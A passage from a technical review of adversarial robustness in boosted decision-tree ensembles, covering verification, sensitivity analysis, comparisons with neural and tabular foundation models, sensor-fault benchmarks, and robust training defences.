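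Speed also affects how much an evaluator can learn. With a limit of ten seconds per input, Silva could show only that the most accurate ordinary spam model was both correct and robust on between 61% and 97% of the test pages at the largest budget. For the large-spread model, the figure was exactly 96%.

These fast proofs require the budget to be fixed before training. If an evaluator later needs a larger budget, the thresholds may be too close together, in which case the team must retrain the model or use a slower verifier. The difficulty of verification also depends on how change is measured. With a per-feature budget, changing one feature leaves the attacker just as free to change the others. If the budget limits the number of changed features or the sum of the changes, the attacker has to choose which trees to target. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification with this second kind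 of budget remains NP-hard even for large-spread models, although their program solved it quickly in practice.

### Proofs about all inputs

Each of these proofs covers only one known input. A proof covering every possible input would be more useful, but local robustness cannot hold everywhere in a model that predicts both classes, because a tiny change to an input next to the decision boundary can flip the prediction.

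In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) therefore look instead for any two inputs that differ only in one or more chosen features but receive different predictions. The model is sensitive to those features if such a pair exists; otherwise, no change to them alone, however large, can flip any prediction.

Such a proof is useful for features that should never decide the outcome alone, such as a person's sex in a loan model or a sensor that outsiders can access. It is less useful for features that should affect the outcome, since a fault detector that uses temperature properly will probably be sensitive to it.

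Ahmad and colleagues also require a minimum gap in confidence, to exclude borderline flips. In their experiments, one input had to have a probability of at least 65% for the positive class and the other at most 35%. The gap can be large. In their example of a two-tree model that recommends television programmes, raising one feature from 6 to 8, on a scale from 0 to 30, moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9.

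This question is harder than local robustness because the solver must also choose the values of all the other features. Ahmad and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extend the result to trees with one split, for which local robustness with a per-feature budget is easy.

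Varshney and colleagues start from another standard puzzle, deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a yes-or-no feature and a tree that adds the number to the score if the feature is "yes". A fourth feature, the one under test, adds −11.5 for "no" and −10.5 for "yes". Changing it can flip the prediction only if the other trees add up to exactly 11. They do when the features for 3 and 8 are "yes" and the feature for 5 is "no", and changing the fourth feature from "no" to "yes" then moves the score from −0.5 to +0.5. Finding a sensitive pair is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

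Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, encodes two copies of the model using yes-or-no variables and weighted sums. The copies share the variables for every feature outside the chosen set. The tool rounds leaf values in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find, so finding no pair proves that none exists. A pair it does find, however, may fall slightly short of the required gap.

The experiments compared SensPB with an SMT encoding and with Veritas, testing each feature separately with a limit of one hour. The table gives average times for ordinary models, except for the digit model, which was robustly trained.

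| Model | SensPB | SMT encoding | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 20 trees | 6 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| RNA sequences, 80 trees | 8 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| Two digits, 50 trees | 15 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| HIGGS, 100 trees | 1,188 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

SensPB also timed out on at least one HIGGS feature. The comparison puts Veritas at a disadvantage because it had to find the largest possible difference between two outputs, while SensPB only had to decide whether a large enough difference existed. Varshney and colleagues later returned to mixed integer programming with a more efficient encoding. Their tool, SViM, can verify models with up to 800 trees of depth 8, including models with more than two classes.

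A search over all inputs can also find pairs that would never occur. In one of Varshney and colleagues' examples, a digit model labels one meaningless blob a 3 and another an 8. SViM can therefore favour pairs whose feature values are common in the data, or exclude regions with little data. With these settings, it found a more worrying pair in which both pictures look like a 3 but the model confidently labels the second an 8. However, if a search excludes some regions and finds no pair, that does not rule out pairs in those regions.

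Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count sensitive regions of the input space to measure how widespread the problem is, which a single sensitive pair cannot show. They divide the input space along every threshold in the model. A region counts as sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across a limited number of thresholds, can move the score by more than a set amount.

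Their small example has two features with two thresholds each, which makes nine regions. The first feature may cross one threshold, and a region is sensitive if that crossing can change the score by more than 80. Only one pair of neighbouring regions qualifies, with scores of −15 and 70, so two of the nine regions are sensitive.

For larger models, the tool XCount splits the problem into parts and estimates the total by random sampling. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. If XCount estimated that 0.8% of regions were sensitive, for example, one could be 90% confident that the true share was below 0.9%. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within the limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per case, compared with 721 for the next best tool. More than half of the cases remained unsolved, although no model had more than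 100 trees or a depth above 6.

The share of sensitive regions also differs from the share of real inputs at risk. A region counts once whether it contains half of the data or none. If most pumps run in the same few regions, a model in which 0.9% of regions are sensitive could be sensitive for nearly all of those pumps or for none.

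## How fragile are boosted models, and compared with what?

Attacks and proofs measure how small a change can flip one model's prediction. Judging whether that change is unusually small requires a comparison with other models on the same task. In the earliest careful comparison, tree ensembles were the least robust. In newer ones, boosted models rank in the middle against adversarial changes and near the top against ordinary sensor faults.

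### Last place on two handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. They took 100 test pictures that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

The XGBoost model, with 1,000 trees of depth 4, misclassified about 5 of the 1,990 test pictures (0.25%), and the random forest about 4 (0.20%). Three other models were about as accurate: a small neural network, a support vector machine (SVM, which compares an input with selected training examples), and a model that takes the best of 30 linear scores for each digit. Two ordinary linear models misclassified about 30 pictures each.

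The two tree ensembles were the least robust on all four measures of change to the input. Even the linear models, which made at least six times as many errors, were harder to fool, so accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness.

The team computed the exact smallest change needed to fool the tree ensembles, the linear models and the 30-score model, but used faster searches that could miss the smallest change for the neural network and the SVM. Those two models may therefore be less robust than they look, even the SVM, which seemed the hardest to fool. The tree ensembles also ranked last among the models with exact results, so the difference in method does not explain their last place overall.

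One of the linear models was also fragile. It concentrated its weights on a few pixels and was much easier to fool than the one that spread its weights out.

A model's fragility on one task may depend more on the data than on the type of model. Most pixels in a digit picture are black, with a value of 0. If the training program puts a threshold halfway between 0 and the next value in the data, raising a pixel by one or two brightness levels can cross it. Results from Einziger and colleagues fit this explanation. For a digit model with 100 trees of depth 3, their solver proved 39.5% of pictures robust to changes of 1 brightness level and 31.5% robust to changes of 5, so most of the flipped predictions needed a change of only 1 level.

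In the same study, the solver found counter-examples for 10–22% of the road signs and 25–90% of the digits, although the models were similarly accurate. Results vary even more between tabular datasets. In Chen and colleagues' exact results for ordinary boosted models, the average minimal adversarial perturbation was about 280 times as large for breast cancer data as for spam web pages. The 2016 ranking is good evidence that accurate tree ensembles can be more fragile than simpler models, but it covers only one task with two digits, which is too little to conclude that they usually are.

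### Deeper trees and more trees

Einziger and colleagues also examined how a boosted model's size affects its robustness. Their house-price models had 50 to 500 trees and depths from 3 to 10, and all fitted the prices about equally well, with R² scores between 0.84 and 0.88. Robustness fell as the number of trees grew. Models of depth 3 were more robust than models of depth 5, which were more robust than those of depth 8 or 10. No timeouts occurred below 500 trees, so timeouts cannot explain the decline up to that size.

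For the digits, the researchers compared five models with almost the same accuracy. They used 200 training pictures and a budget of 1.

| Trees | Depth | Proved robust | Counter-example | No answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 95.6% |
| 65 | 5 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 7 | 52% | 47.5% | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 95.6% |
| 18 | 20 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 95.8% |

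The verified share hardly changes up to depth 7 (one percentage point is only two pictures), then drops by almost half. Einziger and colleagues conclude that, at similar accuracy, models with shallower trees tend to be more robust.

The table cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of trees, however, because the deepest models also have the fewest trees. Having few trees could itself make a model easier to attack. At the learning rate of 0.1 used here, each tree changes the scores only a little, so 18 trees probably cannot raise the correct digit's score as far above the others as 100 trees can, which leaves an attacker a smaller gap to close.

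Other models from the same experiment allow one quantity to vary at a time. The budget is again 1.

| Trees | Depth | Proved robust | Counter-example | No answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 8 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 8 | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% | 97.0% |
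| 100 | 10 | 15% | 25% | 60% | 97.3% |

With 20 trees, increasing the depth from 3 to 10 raised the verified share from 16.5% to 39.5%. Accuracy also rose, from 87.9% to 95.6%, which suggests that the shallow model was too simple for the task. Depth is therefore not harmful in itself. Shallow trees have an advantage only when a model has enough of them to match the accuracy of a deeper one.

More trees also helped on the digits. At depth 3, the verified share more than doubled when the number of trees rose from 20 to 100. At depth 8, it rose from 39.5% with 20 trees to 53.5% with 50, where another 6% of the pictures were undecided.

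For the largest models, the solver timed out too often to establish how robust they are. With 100 trees of depth 10, it proved 15% of the pictures robust and did not finish on 60%, so the true share is between 15% and 75%. This model has the fewest proofs of robustness in the table but also the fewest counter-examples, so it would rank as the least robust by proofs alone and the most robust by counter-examples alone.

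The house-price models became less robust with more trees, while the digit models became more robust, probably because the smaller digit models were underfitted. Adding trees raised their accuracy and widened the lead of the correct class. The house-price models already fitted the data about as well as they could, so extra trees mainly added thresholds. A price model also has no such lead to widen, because the test allows its output to move by the same $100,000 whatever its size.

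A team choosing between equally accurate models can sensibly default to the shallower one, partly because a solver is more likely to finish analyzing it. The digit results don't support sacrificing accuracy to make a model shallower or smaller.

### Success rates above 95%

Recent papers report very high success rates for attacks on tabular models. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) tests one such attack on five public datasets and eight models. The attacker sees only the predicted label, ranks features by their estimated influence on it, and alters the most influential ones, in at most ten steps.

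| Model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 95.8% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 96.1% | 100% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 95.7% | 100% |
| TabPFN (tabular foundation model) | 95.4% | 100% |

A single decision tree and two versions of the language model RoBERTa gave similar results. Because the attack almost always succeeded, these results can't be used to rank the models by robustness. Smaller attack budgets might have revealed differences.

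The success rates are also hard to interpret because the paper gives a step size of 0.1 and a limit of ten steps, but not the size of the final changes. If a step is a tenth of a feature's range, ten steps can move the feature from one end of its range to the other. On the credit-card approval data, the attack on XGBoost used all ten steps on average. An earlier attack by Agarwal and Ratha, which Kazoom and colleagues cite for comparison, flipped 32% of a decision tree's predictions on credit-card approval data, while the new attack flipped 96%. Without the sizes of the changes, readers can't tell how much of that gap comes from a better search and how much from larger changes.

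In two of the datasets, changing the input can change the correct answer. The balance-scale data describe a weight and its distance from the centre on each side of a scale, and the model predicts which way the scale tips. If the left side has a weight of 2 at distance 3 and the right side has a weight of 5 at distance 1, the products are 6 and 5, so the scale tips left. If the attacker lowers the left weight to 1, the products become 3 and 5, and the scale tips right. A perfect model would change its prediction, and that would count as a successful attack. Similarly, altering a square in the tic-tac-toe data can change who has won. XGBoost's 100% on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence of fragility. The results for credit approvals and forest types are more informative, but interpreting them also requires the missing sizes.

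### Boosted models and tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, required the altered rows to obey rules for each dataset, such as the rule that a salary cannot be negative. They attacked nine models on credit scoring, detecting phishing addresses and predicting the survival of intensive-care patients. The attacker knew the whole model and had a distance budget of 0.5. The next table gives the percentage of cases in the class of interest that each model identified before and after the strongest attack.

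| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

XGBoost lost most of its correct predictions on every task, but so did the two foundation models. It did slightly better than they did on credit and intensive care, but worse on phishing. Among all nine models, XGBoost ranked third on credit, sixth on intensive care and fifth on phishing, whereas tree ensembles came last in 2016.

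Neural networks differed far more from each other than XGBoost did from the foundation models. On the credit data, STG still identified 52.6% of the cases after the attack, while another network, RLN, identified almost none. Replacing a boosted model with a neural network could therefore make a system much more or much less robust, depending on the network.

The comparison probably favours XGBoost somewhat, because the attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search, and only the search works on trees. The search may also have stopped too early. The main results used 100 rounds, but on the phishing data, lengthening the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the share of cases the foundation models still identified. A longer search might lower XGBoost's figures too.

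Djilani and colleagues also tested each model on inputs they had altered to fool the others. On the credit data, inputs designed against a neural network called VIME reduced XGBoost to 10.2%, as low as the direct attack did, so keeping the XGBoost model secret would have offered little protection. Secrecy would have helped more on the other tasks, where the strongest attacks designed against other models left XGBoost at 46.6% on phishing and 56.7% on intensive care.

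Newer versions of both foundation models have appeared since, so the exact figures may be out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested some later versions, but mostly with a different kind of attack, which is closer to poisoning than to adversarial perturbation. A foundation model reads a table of labelled examples before it predicts, and they altered that table. For example, flipping the labels of the most central examples lowered the accuracy of three foundation models by about 3 to 4 percentage points. They also trained XGBoost from scratch on the same altered examples.

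One of these tests does show a difference between trees and other models. It replaced every value with its rank in the column, so that 3, 10 and 500 became 1, 2 and 3. This lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 8 percentage points and TabICLv2's by 10. A boosted model trained on ranks should lose little, because its splits depend on the order of the values, not the distances between them.

### Sensor faults

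Most errors in sensor data are not caused by attackers. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when sensors are broken. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from the readings of other sensors. Their benchmark has nine datasets, covering air pollution, heart rate, battery charge, a simulated chemical plant, tyre temperature and the sideways speed of racing cars.

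The researchers simulated ten types of fault:

- a constant bias, or an error that drifts in a straight line or a curve
- random noise and occasional outliers
- readings multiplied by a fixed or growing factor
- high and low readings cut off, either completely or partly
- a sensor stuck at one value

Each fault was applied to one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity. At full severity, a bias fault shifted the readings by three standard deviations.

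The comparison uses three measures. The average error covers all faults, sensors and severities. The relative error is the average error divided by the model's error without faults. The breaking point is the lowest severity at which any fault on any sensor makes the model no better than always predicting the average. The table gives each model's mean rank among nine models, where 1 is best.

| Model | Average error | Relative error | Breaking point |
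|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| CatBoost | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent network) | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 5.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| TST (transformer) | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| PatchTSMixer (simpler network) | 7.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The other three models are versions of the transformer that the researchers trained to resist faults. One of them had the best relative error, with a mean rank of 2.7. XGBoost had the best average error and the best relative error of any model without such training. Its error was typically about 28% higher with faults than without, compared with 72% for the ordinary transformer and 111% for ModernTCN.

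A good relative error can hide a poor starting point, as two of the tasks show.

| Task | Model | Error without faults | Average error with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | XGBoost | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | XGBoost | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Tyre temperature (degrees) | ModernTCN | 2.4 | 11.4 |

ModernTCN's heart-rate error more than doubled with faults, but it was still smaller than XGBoost's error without faults. For tyre temperature, ModernTCN was better than XGBoost when all the sensors worked but far worse when one failed. A team therefore needs to test candidate models on its own task rather than pick XGBoost because it ranks first overall.

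Every model became useless under at least one fault. XGBoost reached its breaking point on all nine datasets, at severities between 5% and 50%. Its rank of 5.6 on this measure shows that its lead in average error does not extend to the worst fault, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant, so the rank does not show that XGBoost is worse than the others.

A breaking point at 5% severity may reflect a large fault. At that level, a bias shifts the readings by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a stuck sensor reports a constant value 0.15 standard deviations above its average, so the model loses all the information from that sensor. A stuck sensor could explain why XGBoost's breaking point for tyre temperature was 5%.

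### Why a model can resist faults and still be easy to fool

The pump model from the first section shows how both results can be true. It gives the faulty pump, at 73 °C and 4 mm/s, a score of +0.375. If the temperature sensor breaks and reads 5,000 °C, the score stays the same because no tree has a threshold above 72 °C. In a model that multiplies temperature by a weight, the same fault would change the score greatly. Yet if someone lowers the reading from 73 °C to 71.9 °C, the pump model predicts a healthy pump.

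The sum of a model's leaf values limits how far any reading can move the prediction, so extreme readings do not cause extreme errors. A sensor stuck at 5,000 °C on a healthy pump would still set off a false alarm, just as a reading of 73 °C would. This limit may be why XGBoost handled noise and outliers better than every other model in the benchmark. Brandt and colleagues attribute the robustness of boosted trees to their structure in general and did not test this explanation.

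A fault in one sensor also leaves the rest of the input intact. The tyre model receives 50 successive readings from each of 11 sensors, or 550 numbers, and a single fault affects 50 of them. Splits on the other 500 still use correct readings. An attacker who controls the whole input can change all 550 numbers, each in the more harmful direction.

An attacker also has far more options than the benchmark covers. With ten faults, 11 sensors and 20 severities, the benchmark tests 2,200 settings on the tyre data. Even an attacker who can only raise or lower each of the 550 numbers by a fixed amount has 2^550 combinations to choose from, a number with 166 digits.

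Even the breaking point is a milder test than an attack. It uses the worst fault, but with the same type, sensor and severity for every input, and the error is measured over the whole test set. An attacker can choose a different change for each input and would look for the few inputs with very large errors, which may exist even when a fault raises the average error only slightly.

The benchmark may also understate the effect of faults, because it never makes two sensors fail at once. In a real plant, a failed power supply or a damaged cable can disable several together, which would leave fewer correct readings to offset the faulty ones. Brandt and colleagues plan to add such cases. They did not attack or verify their XGBoost models, so the smallest change that would cause a serious error in those virtual sensors is unknown.

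## How can a boosted model be made harder to fool?

Most defences work during training. Some add altered inputs to the training data, and others set thresholds that a small change to an input is less likely to cross. Both usually reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, by an amount that varies greatly between datasets.

### Training on fresh attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues attacked their own model throughout training, a method they call adversarial boosting. The model's task was to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program made new altered copies of all 11,876 training pictures to mislead the trees built so far, then fitted the next tree to the originals and the copies together. It could change at most 28 of a picture's 784 pixels, too few to turn a 2 into a 6, so the original labels stayed correct.

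The finished model misclassified 0.20% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, although its trees had to be deeper (6 levels instead of 4). It was the most robust model in the study against an attacker who changes as few pixels as possible, but it was easier to fool than the ordinary model by the other three measures of change. The exact solver had not finished after a day, so the reported figures are the smallest changes it found in an hour. Smaller changes may exist, so the gain in robustness is somewhat uncertain. This does not affect the finding that the model was easier to fool by the other three measures, because the solver found actual changes smaller than those the ordinary model required.

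Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees cause the problem. At round 500, for example, the program attacks the 499 existing trees but can adjust only the new one. The first trees stay in the final model with their fragile thresholds unchanged. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because training adjusts the whole network after each attack.

This may explain why the method did not help against small changes to many pixels, but not why it made the model worse. A mismatch between the training and test attacks could explain both. A model has to spread its decision over many pixels to resist 28 large changes, which may give an attacker who can slightly change every pixel more thresholds to cross. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, conclude from the same result that the attacks used in training must closely match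 the expected ones.

Later experiments support this. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained boosted models on a mixture of original and freshly attacked inputs, but used a per-feature budget for both the attacks and the tests. They measured the robust error, the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies as they are or after some change within the budget. The robust error for telling the digits 2 and 6 apart fell from 89.6% to 15.1% with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method was less reliable on German road signs. With a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 256, the robust error fell from 31.4% to 26.7% for telling a 30 sign from a 70 sign, but rose from 6.0% to 8.4% for telling a 100 sign from a roadworks sign.

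A simpler method attacks the finished model once and retrains it from scratch, so that even the first tree learns from altered inputs. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack this way, adding one altered example for every four originals. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, the gain was only 0.075, though the retrained model also resisted the two other attacks slightly better. One of the two retrained random forests got worse, falling from 0.769 to 0.720 on the phishing data. The researchers think the altered examples, made with the largest budget in the tests, were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust. They tested robustness with attacks rather than proving it, so a stronger attack might remove part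 of the gain.

### Robust splitting

Chen and colleagues' training program compares splits by their worst-case gain. It assumes that an attacker will move the training examples to make each split as useless as possible, and picks the split with the highest gain after that:

best split = max over features and thresholds of (min over allowed changes of the gain)

A split tests only one feature, which simplifies the inner minimum. With a budget of ε and a threshold of η, only examples whose value for that feature lies between η − ε and η + ε can change sides.

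The earlier variant of the pump example, in which pump D reads 71.9 °C and pump E 72.1 °C, shows how this works. An ordinary program still splits at 72 °C. With a budget of 1 in each feature's own unit, an attacker can push only D (healthy) and E (faulty) across that threshold, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Left group | Right group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither crosses | A, B, C, D | E, F | 3 |
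| Both end up on the left | A, B, C, D, E | F | 1.2 |
| Both end up on the right | A, B, C | D, E, F | 0.67 |
| They swap sides | A, B, C, E | D, F | 0 |

After the swap, each group is half healthy and half faulty, so the split's worst-case gain is 0. Splitting at a vibration of 5 mm/s, which separates pump B from the rest, or at a temperature of about 77 °C, which separates pump F, has a worst-case gain of 1.2, because no pump lies within 1 unit of either threshold. The robust program picks one of these two splits, which makes the tree harder to fool but less informative about unaltered pumps, since the ordinary gain drops from 3 to 1.2. With the original readings of 66 °C and 78 °C, no pump is within 1 °C of the 72 °C threshold, and both programs choose the same split.

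Two movable examples have four possible arrangements, but 20 have more than a million, and the program would have to search them for every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases: nothing moves, all movable examples go left, all go right, or all swap sides. They use the lowest of the four gains. This is fast, but the true worst case can be lower still, so the method comes with no guarantee. It required only a small change to XGBoost.

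### Gains and costs

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and robustly trained XGBoost models on 11 datasets, seven of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change that a label-only attack found, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Training budget | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Change needed, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 |
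| Ten kinds of clothing | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.168 → 0.406 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.215 → 0.411 |
| Spam web pages | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 |

On the ten digits, the average change that fooled the model rose from about 18 brightness levels to 95, with no loss of accuracy. On the RNA data, robustness improved much less, and errors rose from 35 to 120 per thousand sequences. The higher accuracy on breast cancer amounts to about two more correct answers in 137 test cases.

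A label-only attack can miss smaller changes, so these figures overstate how robust the models are, though not necessarily how much they improved. For the digits 2 and 6, the average change computed by the exact program rose from 0.064 to 0.315, a factor of almost five, compared with 2.4 under the attack. Adversarial boosting had failed to help against per-feature changes on this task. On the RNA data, the exact average rose from 0.034 to 0.054.

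The difference between digits and RNA probably comes from where the data lie. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit pictures are fully black or fully white, which leaves room for thresholds in the middle of the scale. If most values of a feature lie close together, every useful threshold is close to many examples, and robust splitting loses information by avoiding them. A training budget of 0.2 treats all examples in a band covering 40% of a feature's range as movable across the threshold. A smaller budget should therefore reduce accuracy less, but when Andriushchenko and Hein trained Chen and colleagues' model on the RNA data with a budget of 0.025, it still misclassified 10.2% of unaltered sequences, compared with 3.4% for their ordinary model.

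### Training against the worst-case loss

Robust splitting considers one node at a time, but an attacker has to change the score of the whole model. Andriushchenko and Hein's training method therefore minimises the loss at the lowest score an attacker can reach. Two pictures from the four-tree example show how this changes what training prioritises. The budget is 3, and the loss is the exponential loss described earlier.

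| Pixel values | Score | Ordinary loss | Lowest score within the budget | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101, 58, 200 | 1.3 | 0.27 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| 150, 61, 200 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training puts more weight on the second picture, which has the lower score. Under the worst-case loss, the first picture counts more than three times as much, because an attacker can flip the model's prediction only for the first.

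For one-split trees, the shortcut described earlier gives the exact worst-case loss. To add a tree, the training program tries thresholds just outside the range within which each training example can be perturbed. For each threshold, it finds the two leaf values that minimise the total worst-case loss, then it keeps the best combination of threshold and leaf values. Finding the leaf values for a fixed threshold is a convex problem, so the program cannot get stuck at a poor solution. If a range of thresholds gives the same loss, it takes the middle of the range.

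For deeper trees, the program adds up each tree's separate worst case, which gives an upper bound on the true loss. After growing each tree, it prunes any branches that would raise this bound, so every new tree lowers it. The guarantee applies only to the training data, so new inputs still need their own proofs.

The next table compares boosted models whose trees have depth 4. Each cell gives the error on unaltered test inputs, followed by the robust error, which the researchers computed exactly.

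| Task | Budget | Ordinary | Robust splitting | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 0.5% / 6.9% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |
| Signs: 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 14.2% / 31.4% | 11.5% / 28.8% | 13.8% / 20.9% |
| Signs: 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% / 6.0% | 1.5% / 9.7% | 2.6% / 4.7% |

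Training on the worst-case loss gave the lowest robust error on all eight tasks in the study, including these five. The speed-sign model was still unsafe, since it misread, or could be made to misread, about one sign in five. On the roadworks task, the robust error fell by 1.3 percentage points while the ordinary error rose by 1.7. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, because the extra ordinary errors occur even without an attack.

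Andriushchenko and Hein also compared the models' split thresholds for the digits 2 and 6. In their robustly trained model, nearly all the thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 could not move it across them. The ordinary model and the model trained on fresh attacks both had many thresholds close to 0 or 1. The second result fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that training on fresh attacks leaves fragile splits in place.

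This training also makes robustness easier to prove. For the ordinary digit model, quickly adding up each tree's worst case gave an upper bound of 100% on the robust error, when the true figure was 89.6%. For the robustly trained model, the same calculation gave 4.1%, close to the true 3.8%.

On standard image tasks, the method matched many of the provably robust neural networks of 2019. On all ten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3, its robust error was provably no more than 12.5%, compared with 8.1% for the best network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it misclassified 58% of the pictures before any attack. Boosted trees that test single pixels are poor at recognising photographed objects, even with robust training.

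### Realistic attackers and faster training

A single perturbation limit for every feature is often unrealistic. A spammer can add words to an email more easily than change the age of the sending account. Vos and Verwer's method, GROOT, lets the user set a separate limit for each feature, allow a feature to move only up or only down, or fix it completely. Honest senders don't try to get their messages marked as spam, so the user can also specify that only one class attacks, and what fraction of that class is expected to try.

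GROOT also finds the worst case for each split with a formula instead of checking four cases. Suppose a threshold leaves 20 honest emails on each side. Of the spam emails, 4 are certain to stay on the left, 10 are certain to stay on the right, and another 10 are close enough to the threshold that the attacker can put them on either side. The formula shows that the attacker should place 8 of these 10 on the left. Each side then has 20 honest emails and 12 spam emails, so the split doesn't help separate spam from honest email.

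On 14 small datasets with a budget of 0.1, single GROOT trees classified about 77% of test inputs correctly under the worst possible attack, compared with about 56% for ordinary trees. GROOT made no difference on two of the datasets because the ordinary trees already used features with widely separated values. GROOT trained about 100 times faster than TREANT, an earlier method with similar accuracy under attack. Vos and Verwer tested only single trees and left boosting for later work.

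Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, identify a weakness in GROOT and in Chen and colleagues' splitting method. An input close to several thresholds can reach several leaves of the same tree, and it is safe only if all of them give the right class. Both methods send each training example to just one leaf, so they can overlook another reachable leaf that gives the wrong class. Guo and colleagues prove that methods of this kind minimise a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The bound can fall while the worst-case loss rises. In some of their experiments, the number of training examples open to attack increased as the trees grew.

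Their own method counts the examples that can reach at least one wrong leaf anywhere in the tree, and makes a split only if doing so lowers this number. They combine the trees with AdaBoost, an older form of boosting that gives more weight to examples the previous trees got wrong. The table shows average accuracy under attack on 18 two-class tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
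| Ordinary AdaBoost | 9.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' boosted trees | 55.0% |
| Random forest of GROOT trees | 74.9% |
| Guo and colleagues' boosted trees | 79.2% |

The new method was significantly better than Andriushchenko and Hein's on nine tasks, worse on two and about equal on seven. The nine appear to include three photograph tasks with 3,072 features, on which the older method did not finish within 12 hours. The new method's main advantage is that it was about ten times faster.

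### Smoothing with random noise

With smoothing, the model makes a prediction by classifying many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returning the most common answer. If a large majority of the copies agree, a small change to the input cannot reverse the vote, and a formula gives the size of change that is guaranteed to be safe. For most models, this takes around 100,000 noisy copies per input, and there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

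In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) remove the sampling from randomized smoothing for models made of one-split trees. Each of these trees tests a single feature, so if the noise is independent across features, a program can calculate the exact probability of every possible score.

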